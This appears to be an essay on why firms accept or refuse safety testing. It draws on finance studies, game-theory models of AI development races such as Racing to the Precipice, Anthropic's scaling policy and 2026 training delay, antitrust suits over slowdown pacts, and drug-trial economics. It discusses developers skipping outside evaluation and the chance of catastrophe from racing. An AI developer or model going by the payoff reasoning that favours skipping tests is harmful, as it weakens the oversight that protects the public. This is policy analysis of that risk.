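Financial strain seems to harm customers too. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt, or closer to distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They found supporting evidence in two industry-wide falls in cash flow that the firms had not caused. Firms with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. A recall happens only if someone notices the defect and the firm acts on it, so if many struggling firms hide defects, recalls understate the effect of debt.

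*Running on Empty* (Matsa, 2011) used the government's consumer price data to show that heavily indebted supermarkets ran out of goods more often. They apparently let shelves go empty to save cash for debt payments, even at the risk of losing customers.

Whether the lender can make the firm pay also seems to matter. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, a comparison of China and the United States, found that debt was associated with more product failures under strict enforcement and fewer under weak enforcement.

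Lenders would not necessarily favor careful testing. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse at firms that had broken a loan covenant, which gives lenders more say over how the firm operates. The study attributes the decline to lenders' pressure to cut costs. A lender may well oppose both a reckless product launch and spending on the people who would check the product.

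### When money is plentiful and time is short

Companies with more money are not always more careful. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that when world metal prices rose, American metal mines earned more, but injuries and violations of safety rules also rose substantially. In contrast, events that gave the mines more cash without making their metal more valuable reduced injuries.

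A price boom gives a mine more money for safety but also makes every hour of stopped production more expensive. In these mines, the cost of stopping generally mattered more than the extra money. An AI developer could be in the same position if investors give it billions because they expect an enormous market. It could easily afford a two-month test, but it would also have much more to lose from the delay.

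### From skimping on safety to refusing a test

These economists measured accidents, injuries, recalls, closures and empty shelves, not whether a firm agreed to let outsiders test it. Studies of airlines and factories could show little about consent in any case, because AI developers can often refuse outside testing, while American law subjects airlines to federal safety regulation and requires many employers to show inspectors their injury records.

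A developer could accept more outside tests as its cash runs down, even if it also cuts its own safety work. A firm that needs money gains more from proving to investors that its product is sound. It might also welcome outsiders who do work that it can no longer pay its own staff to do, especially if someone else pays them. However, a firm that skimps on safety may also avoid testers because it has more to hide and less time to spare.

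A firm short of cash could also cut only the safety work that outsiders can't see. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules, which seems to contradict the injury results. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this earlier sample was small and did not follow the same workplaces over time. They also suggest that firms short of money may cut safety in ways that hurt workers without breaking any rule an inspector checks. An AI developer could similarly cut its in-house safety team from forty people to ten while still giving outside testers two weeks with each new model, and the number of evaluations it accepted would stay the same.

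The evidence makes it fairly likely that a shortage of cash leads firms to spend less on safety, though the average reduction is modest. The claim that it also leads them to refuse outside evaluation is an inference. This is most plausible for a long test that would hold up a launch just before a funding round, when delay costs the most and a bad result would do the most harm. The inference is much weaker for tests that are short or run during development. To check it directly, a researcher would need to know which evaluations each developer turned down and how many months of cash it had at the time. AI companies' cash positions differ enough to make the comparison worthwhile, but outsiders have no record of refusals that nobody announces.

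## Does expecting a single winner discourage testing?

A developer with enough cash to last for years may still refuse outside testing if it expects a winner-take-all market, because it could lose the whole business by waiting two months. That risk depends on whether its rivals also wait, so economists usually study the problem with game theory, which models situations where each player's best choice can depend on what the others do.

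### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. Each can test its product before release or skip the test, and a firm that skips it loses 20 on average from accidents. If both make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one tests, it arrives late and gets 20, while its rival gets 80. One firm's payoffs are then:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
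| Firm tests | 50 | 20 |
| Firm skips | 80 − 20 = 60 | 50 − 20 = 30 |

Skipping testing is better in both columns, so each firm skips it regardless of what it expects the other to do. Both end up with 30, although they would have had 50 each if both had tested.

Now suppose that, with the same accidents and market size as before, arriving late loses a firm far fewer sales, so a lone tester still gets 45 and its rival 55. Skipping then brings 35 instead of 50 if the rival tests, and 30 instead of 45 if it doesn't, so both firms test. The firms' best choice switches when a lone tester gets 30, because testing then loses it 20 in sales, the same amount it would lose to accidents by skipping.

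A firm has to guess how steep the prize is. If it thinks the steep version is 70 percent likely and the flat version 30 percent, it expects a lone tester to get 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 45 = 27.5, and it skips the test. Expecting a single winner therefore discourages testing just as much when the expectation is wrong. Investors who paid a share price that only a dominant firm could justify may well press the firm to skip the test too.

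The market's value also matters. If the market is worth 1,000 and accidents still cost 20, a firm that tests alone in the flat version gets 450 instead of 500. It would lose 50 in sales to avoid 20 in accident costs, so both firms skip the test even though neither expects to win the whole market.

### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and the winner may cause a disaster that ruins everyone. The model has four main quantities:

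- Each team has a **capability**, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.
- Each team chooses its **safety**, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and it avoids disaster with probability *s*.
- **Enmity**, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster.
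- The **number of teams** is *n*.

An enmity of 1 is an extreme winner-take-all expectation, since losing the race is then as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, because the winner succeeds with probability *s* and gets *e* more than if the rival had succeeded. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1.

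If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. It therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

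With μ set at 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands must choose for the average case, in which cutting safety helps only a little. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, so the danger is greatest when all of them are weak. When everyone's capability is public, a close race is dangerous even between two strong teams. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when skill matters less and enmity is low. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent if teams know only their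 own capability and 42 percent if they know everyone's.

This complicates the case for outside evaluation, since developers can learn from published scores how close their rivals are. But the teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another's precautions, so the model omits one of the main reasons for making testing visible.

### When rivals can respond

Real developers release one model after another. Suppose the two firms play the steep version of the game every year, and each tests until it sees the other skip, then never tests again. A firm that skips gets 60 instead of 50 that year, then 30 instead of 50 every year after. Each firm will therefore keep testing if it values next year's money at least a third as much as this year's. If its rival would take two years to notice a skipped test, that threshold rises to about 58 percent. Outside evaluators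 could therefore help keep both firms testing by quickly revealing who has stopped. But if one release decides the market permanently, a firm that skips can't be punished in later years.

Some newer models include delays of this kind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models research that creates a danger shared by all firms, with each firm's internal progress becoming visible only after a lag. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms can race forever when the risk of disaster is low but not when it is high, and that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This qualifies the earlier warning that knowing a rival is close may tempt a team into one big gamble. In a long race, firms can't hold each other to a slower pace if they can't see what the others are doing. Frontier AI looks more like the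 long race, so I expect published evaluations to help more than they hurt.

A monopoly would not remove all of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the incentive to race into impatience, the share of the hazard that falls on others, and competition with rivals. Only competition depends on expecting to beat someone, so a developer with no rivals could still hurry because other people would bear much of the harm.

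The chance of getting caught also reduces the incentive to skip testing. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a population of developers that either always or never take precautions, where those that never do may be found out at each step of the race. In the steep two-firm game, a one-in-eight chance of losing the whole 80 would cancel the gain from skipping tests when the rival tests.

Researchers have also had people play such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a safe move takes a company one step forward at a cost, while an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps but adds to the risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader wins 100. Only a winner can suffer the setback, which wipes out all its earnings, so a company that is behind risks nothing by playing unsafe unless it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised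 AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who lagged were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A simple game is only a rough guide to how company boards behave, but the result suggests that the developer in second or third place may be the hardest to persuade to wait for a test.

### How much is a lead worth in AI?

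Suppose the two firms' products sell for 24 months, testing takes two months, and customers switch freely. A rival that skips the test has the market to itself for two months, which is worth about 8 of the 100, and the firms then split the other 92 evenly. The lone tester gets 46, so testing pays. But if the rival permanently locks in just over a third of the later sales and the firms split the rest, the tester's share falls below 30 and testing no longer pays.

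The leading AI models are close in capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei was explaining how damaging a delay was, so he had some reason to stress how close the race is. Several Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a comparable open-weight model appears within a year, a leader has only that long to charge for abilities that nobody else offers.

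OpenAI had a large head start with ChatGPT, but *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as currently winning the race. Investors continue to fund several competitors, which they would be unlikely to do if they were sure which one would take the whole market. However, they may be buying shares in each because they expect a single winner and don't know which company it will be. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. In a market that large, losing even a small share could outweigh the cost of accidents.

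It is less clear whether customers stay with the first supplier. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) uses the phrase "winner takes more" for races in which the leader gains an advantage without taking the whole market, and lists switching costs, reputation, data, hardware and talent among the benefits of being first. A business that only sends questions to a model can change supplier fairly easily, but one that has connected a developer's agents to its files and rebuilt its staff's routines around them has much more to redo. The advantage of being first could therefore grow as customers rely more on agents.

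The best argument for expecting a single winner is that AI increasingly does AI research. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason. A two-month lead makes a developer's model about 12 percent more capable than its rival's if capabilities double every year, but twice as capable if they double every two months. A two-month delay for testing therefore puts a developer much further behind when progress is faster.

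Faster progress doesn't by itself make the lead permanent, because the follower still reaches each level two months later. The leader would also have to use its advantage to shut others out, perhaps by buying up scarce computing power, or improve its research in ways others couldn't copy. The evidence from 2026 fits a market in which leads are valuable but short. A developer that expects automated research to change this could still rationally refuse a long test today.

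### Safety steps that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, addresses this problem. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would bring its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would be in the same position as the lone tester who gets 20.

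An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
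- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" here means, roughly, that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or has doubled the pace of AI progress. In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation in which the two-firm game predicts the most skimping. That situation is quite likely because developers are only a few months apart. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but this leaves the decision to its own judgment.

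Anthropic attaches fewer conditions to outside evaluation than to its other promises. Its policy lists outside review of its risk reports among the things it plans to do regardless of competitors. Amodei likewise committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, whereas his proposed limits on the pace of progress require coordination across the industry, some forms of which need government support. The game helps explain the difference, because embedded evaluators need not delay a release by much, and a developer that accepts them alone may keep nearly half the market. Evaluators could also provide the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's other promises depend on.

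### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic then slowed down without a matching promise from its rivals. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, or how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week delay is almost half of Anthropic's lead.

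The delay counts against the simplest version of the winner-take-all argument, in which no developer can risk waiting. But Anthropic was unusually well placed to wait. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that it had just raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing and another $26 billion privately. The delay also gave Anthropic's own staff time to work, so it is weaker evidence of how long the company would wait for outsiders to finish a test.

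In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction but argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. A company that can give up six weeks on its own would have much more trouble giving up six years.

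### Why a joint promise is legally risky

In the steep game, both firms would gain from a binding promise to test, but American competition law makes some such promises risky. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan reported that the consumers were seeking an injunction and triple damages under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade (*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026).

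The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. It treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and other executives' favorable replies as acceptance. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies need not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. A developer might therefore hesitate even to announce that it will slow down if others do.

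The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, but the Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. In that 1978 case, the Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe work.

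Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to testing than to a slowdown, because a developer can invite outside evaluators without making an agreement with a competitor. One of the Chamber's experts suggested that a standard-setting organization could address safety within existing law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. A shared standard for what evaluators examine would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on when to release.

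### Can a reputation for safety win customers?

Under the game's assumptions so far, a lone tester only loses customers. If some buyers prefer a tested product, the tester could win some customers back. In the steep version, testing becomes the better choice once a reputation for safety moves more than 10 of the 100 from the rival to the tester.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an interest in this conclusion, and his account is mostly about hiring. Anthropic's commercial success shows that a developer can advertise caution and still sell a great deal,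 but customers may buy its models because they like them, rather than because of the company's caution.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead by example also has to stay near the front, which pushes its rivals to develop AI faster. He points out that Amodei himself thinks the approach works to some extent for a company that is behind, so the company does not have to be first.

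Customers, like investors, need proof that a developer is careful, so a developer that wants a reputation for care has a reason to invite outside evaluators. If its rivals respond by inviting them too, it loses its advantage with cautious buyers. But it is also no longer the only firm arriving late, and in the two-firm game each firm is back to 50.

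## Why do drug start-ups pay for trials they may fail?

A young drug company has most of the features that might make a firm refuse testing. It spends investors' money for years before it sells anything, it races other companies for patents, and it often has only one product, so a single bad result can put it out of business. It still pays for trials in patients, although only about one in fifteen drugs that enter them reaches the market.

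Drug start-ups pay for these trials partly because American law bans the sale of a new drug without them. The law can't be the whole explanation, because investors can invest in industries that have no such law, and drug makers sent their products to outside reviewers for decades before anyone forced them to.

### The doctors' council of 1905

At the start of the twentieth century, an American company could sell almost any remedy without showing that it was safe or worked, and many companies kept their ingredients secret. In 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the main organization of American doctors, created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to examine these products. Simmons, who edited the AMA's journal, explained in *Letter from Chicago* (1905) that the council was technically an advisory committee on the journal's advertising. In practice it would judge products even if no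 one wanted to advertise them, and list the ones it approved in a book for doctors.

The council's secretary, Puckner, described the rules in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future* (1919). A company had to declare what was in its product and make no untrue or grossly exaggerated claims, and the product had to show promise of working. Promise is a much lower standard than proof, but the rules still excluded a secret mixture that claimed to cure everything.

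Companies took part because they wanted to reach doctors. According to *Time Line*, a chronology of American drug regulation, they had to submit evidence to the council and outside experts before they could advertise in the AMA's journal and related ones. This made the AMA a gatekeeper, a party whose refusal keeps a firm from money or a market. The AMA tried to extend its influence by asking other medical journals to refuse advertisements for remedies the council hadn't passed, but *Advertising Unofficial Preparations* (1908) argued that an independent journal should not comply and predicted that many wouldn't. Michigan's state medical journal did adopt a rule against remedies the council had rejected, but *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused it of continuing to take the advertisers' money.

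Doctors also began to treat a missing approval as a bad sign, much as Grossman's buyers treat an unlabeled box of apples. A California medical journal told its readers in 1907 to distrust any remedy not on the council's list. An angry reply, *Look for the Union Label* (1907), called this the start of a boycott and pointed out that the council had originally promised not to let absence from the list count against a product. The council probably could not have kept that promise once enough good products were on the list.

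The scheme did not reach the whole drug market, since a company that sold its tonic to the public through newspapers had little need of doctors or their journals. The Food and Drug Administration's *The History of Drug Regulation* credits the AMA with controlling "a substantial part" of the market. CSTS's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes* recounts that after 1924 drug advertising paid a growing share of the association's expenses, while the council and a sister committee on foods gave advertisers a Seal of Acceptance. The AMA had come to depend on income from the companies it was judging. It ended the program in 1955.

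### What the laws of 1938 and 1962 required

A 1906 federal law banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs but didn't require anyone to test a drug before selling it. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without checking whether it was toxic. It killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

Congress responded in 1938 by requiring the maker of a new drug to send the FDA evidence of its safety before selling it. The maker could start selling if the agency didn't object within a set period, normally 60 days. The law did not require evidence that the drug worked.

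In 1962, Congress required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The law also required the FDA to approve a drug before a company could sell it. Until then, a company could sell a drug if the FDA had not objected in time.

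Disasters prompted both laws, so drug companies' investors deserve little credit for them. But the laws greatly reduced what investors could gain by skipping a test. In the two-firm game, a firm that skipped could take 80 of the 100 from a rival that tested. No drug company has that option, so one that spends seven years on trials doesn't fall behind a rival that skips them.

### What the trials cost and how many drugs survive them

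Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases before they ask for approval. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate the size, cost and length of each phase for drugs that go on to win approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share of drugs that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023.

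| Stage | Main question | Patients per trial | Average cost of the stage (2018 dollars) | Length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe enough to continue? | 51 | $7.1 million | 28 months | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | 235 | $21.0 million | 34 months | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it work, and is it safe, in a large group? | 630 | $89.3 million | 38 months | 55% |
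| FDA review | Does the evidence justify approval? | – | $2.6 million | 16 months | 92% |

Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, about 47 pass it, 13 get through Phase II, 7 get through Phase III and 6 or 7 reach the market. Norstella reports that the share of drugs passing Phase I fell from more than 75 percent in 2006–08 to less than 40 percent in the latest three-year period. It attributes the drop partly to better early measurements, which let companies abandon a weak drug before the expensive trials, and also to harder diseases and more crowded markets.

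The phases can overlap or have long gaps between them. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, reports that the whole clinical process took a median of 10 years in 2025. IQVIA's research director, Roland, writes in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (2026) that this matches the longest median of the past decade, and that industry-wide success rates did not change from the year before.

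Published costs per drug vary widely, mainly because estimates include different things. Sertkaya and colleagues found an average cash cost of $173 million for a drug that succeeds, including laboratory work and studies after approval. Adding the cost of drugs that failed raises this to $516 million, and adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879 million. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* made similar adjustments for 38 drugs approved in 2019 and found a median of $708 million but a mean of $1.31 billion, because a few drugs were extremely expensive to develop. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) uses the research spending of the 20 largest drug companies and the number of drugs in their late-stage pipelines to estimate an average of $2.67 billion per drug for 2025, including failures. The most relevant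 figure for a start-up with one drug is the cost of its next trial, which is much smaller.

### Why a trial that will probably fail is worth buying

Suppose a start-up is about to begin Phase II trials of a drug that would be worth $1 billion on the day of its approval. At the success rates in the table, the drug has a 14 percent chance of approval, which rises to 51 percent if it passes Phase II. Net of the costs of the remaining stages, the drug is worth about $95 million before Phase II and $415 million after passing it.

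The start-up can't sell its drug without a trial, so it pays $21 million for one that it has a 72 percent chance of failing. It still comes out $95 million ahead on average. If investors demand an 11 percent yearly return while they wait, the gain shrinks to about $35 million.

A good result can also release the next installment, or tranche, of venture money. Investors might promise $60 million, pay $15 million upfront and release the rest only if a Phase I trial shows that patients tolerate the drug. They would find it much harder to base such a contract on a vague goal like "good progress", because they and the company could disagree about whether it had been met. In May 2025 BioWorld reported that Grin Therapeutics had raised $140 million as its drug headed into Phase III, along with a deal worth up to another $570 million for rights outside North America. An earlier version of the drug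 had failed a Phase II trial for nerve pain 15 years before.

Larger drug companies use the same evidence to decide what to buy. Deloitte found that 61 percent of the drugs in the late-stage pipelines of the 20 largest companies originated outside those companies. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025* (2026) reported 68 takeovers, partnerships and licensing deals above $2 billion in 2025, worth $360 billion in total, while all new stock market listings in the sector raised only $3 billion. For many start-ups, the most realistic way to repay investors is to sell the drug or the company to a large firm whose scientists will examine the trial data closely.

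Investors want trial results because a drug's value depends on whether it works. A drug that doesn't work can't win approval, and one that works well will probably sell. Investors learn much less about an AI model's future sales from a test of whether it helps people build weapons, so an AI developer can't expect a good result to quadruple the company's value.

Patents reduce what a company loses by waiting, but don't eliminate the loss. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, and a company usually files before its trials begin. Since 1984, US law has let companies recover part of the time lost to trials and review, up to five years, as long as no more than 14 years of protection remain after approval. Suppose a company already holds a patent when trials start in year three of the patent's term, finishes them in year ten and wins approval in year eleven, with nine years left. It can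 recover half of the seven years of trials and the whole year of review, which brings its remaining protection to 13.5 years. Separate rules keep copies of a new drug off the market for several years even without a patent.

Delay is still expensive. Deloitte put the average forecast of peak yearly sales for a late-stage drug at $598 million, so losing a month of peak sales would cost about $50 million. Another company may also reach the market first with a different molecule for the same disease. But a rival can't simply copy the drug and sell it while its inventor is still testing, which makes a ten-year wait tolerable.

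If protection makes investors more patient, stronger protection should attract more of them to early research. *Moving Beyond the Valley of Death* (Kim, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2019) provides evidence of this from a European law that rewards companies for developing drugs for rare diseases, notably with ten years of market exclusivity. Venture investors became more likely to fund early-stage companies in the fields the law affected most.

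A company that can't raise the money for a trial often gives up the drug, because it can't legally sell the drug without one. *Real Effects of Equity Markets on Innovation* gives the example of Marshall Edwards, which stopped developing a cancer drug in 2009 for financial reasons. An AI developer that is short of money could still release its model without waiting for outside testers.

### Who runs a drug trial, and who checks it

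Drug trials are less independent than their reputation suggests. The company that wants to sell the drug, called the sponsor, usually designs and pays for the trial, and either runs it or hires a contractor to run it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials, of which 329 had at least one author from industry. In 123 of them, only industry staff analyzed the data.

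Outsiders check this work at several points:

- The FDA sees the plan before the first trial in people and normally has 30 days to stop it.
- An ethics board decides whether the risks to patients are acceptable and whether patients will get an honest explanation of them. The sponsor may pay the board's fee.
- In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside experts looks at the results as they arrive, while the sponsor's own team generally can't see which treatment is doing better. The sponsor usually appoints the members, but they can recommend stopping the trial. BioWorld reported one such panel that advised ending a trial for a skin disease after looking at the first 30 patients, because the drug seemed unlikely to help.
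- After the trials, FDA staff examine the data on individual patients, often redo the analysis and may inspect the clinics.

Outside evaluators of a new drug mainly approve, monitor and recheck trials that the company runs on its own product. Only the FDA can refuse to let the drug onto the market.

Sponsorship still seems to affect what doctors read. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The evidence on harms was too limited to show whether sponsored studies differed from the rest.

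Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment), so sloppy methods don't explain the gap. However, the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than in other studies.

Sponsored drugs might also do better in trials because companies sponsor trials of better drugs. To separate this effect from bias, *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials of the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives under different sponsors. Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49 percent more effective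 when its maker sponsored the trial.

Oostrom attributes most of this effect to publication bias, since trials with results that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. The sponsored trials did not differ much from the others in patients, doses or length. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require companies to register trials publicly in advance. Registration makes it harder for a company to run five trials and mention only the best two, the trick Milgrom's salesman relied on. A company applying for approval must also give the FDA its unpublished studies, so the agency can judge the drug better than a doctor who reads only the journals.

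### When plentiful cash leads to too many trials

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, found that rich start-ups did not have the soundest testing programs, which suggests that shortage of cash is not the main reason firms avoid tests. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, all from publicly traded companies. They compared mature firms with early-stage firms, which had little revenue and usually no drug on the market, and split the early-stage firms by whether they had more than $30 million in cash.

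| Type of firm | Drugs in Phase I | Entered Phase II within two years | Of those, entered Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45.3%) | 22 (34.9%) |
| Early-stage, less cash | 55 | 28 (50.9%) | 7 (25.0%) |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 31 (75.6%) | 1 (3.2%) |

The cash-rich young firms took three-quarters of their drugs into Phase II, and almost none of those went further. Tumors shrank in about 4 percent of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12 percent in mature firms' trials.

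Guedj and Scharfstein think managers kept weak drugs going because they had nothing else to work on. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $20 million and has a 10 percent chance of producing a drug worth $150 million. It loses $5 million on average, so shareholders would do better to stop. A manager who values keeping her company and her job at $6 million will go ahead if the company already has the cash. If she has to raise it, investors will probably refuse. At a mature firm, executives can move the money to a better drug without closing the firm. The problem resembles risk-shifting, except that managers are gambling with shareholders' money.

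Guedj and Scharfstein found that young firms' drugs were about as novel as the others, which is evidence against the more flattering explanation that young firms fail more often because they attempt bolder drugs that earn more when they succeed. The few that reached the market also sold less, averaging $12.7 million in their first year against $99.7 million for mature firms' drugs, though the comparison included only seven launches by young firms.

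The cash result also depends on small numbers, especially the one drug out of 31. When Guedj and Scharfstein used a different method that accounts for how long each drug took to advance, young firms with a lot of cash and those with little looked similar at the step from Phase II to Phase III. Cash was not randomly assigned, and firms that raise a lot during a boom may differ in other ways. The sample also leaves out private companies, where venture investors have most of their control. Funding in installments might restrain managers at those companies, or investors might push a drug into the next phase to make the company easier to take public.

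Even partners with their own money at stake didn't seem to help. About 62 percent of the young firms' drugs had an alliance with another company, typically a large drug maker that helped pay for the trials. Those drugs were about as likely to advance as the rest.

A biotech manager who agrees to another trial may therefore be acting recklessly. The next trial is the only way to keep a drug in development, so a manager who can't face giving up will want more testing. Some of the harm falls on patients in those trials, who take a drug that a more careful company would have dropped.

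### Theranos and the missing gate

Theranos shows what health investors may accept when no regulator requires evidence before a product is sold. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003 and later claimed that its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. It began offering tests to patients in Walgreens drugstores in 2013.

A company generally needs the FDA's permission to sell a new testing device to other laboratories, but the FDA had long chosen not to require permission for tests that a laboratory designs and uses itself. Theranos ran its patients' samples in its own laboratories, so it could start without showing the FDA that its results were accurate. Another federal agency certified those laboratories, but it mainly checked staff, procedures and quality control, and did not require proof that a new test gave medically useful answers. The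 FDA cleared one Theranos test, for a herpes virus, in July 2015, nearly two years after the Walgreens launch.

By then the company had raised more than $700 million. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, accused Holmes of raising the money by fraud. Theranos's own machine could perform only a small number of tests, and it ran most of the others on equipment bought from other manufacturers. Investors had heard that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was a little over $100,000.

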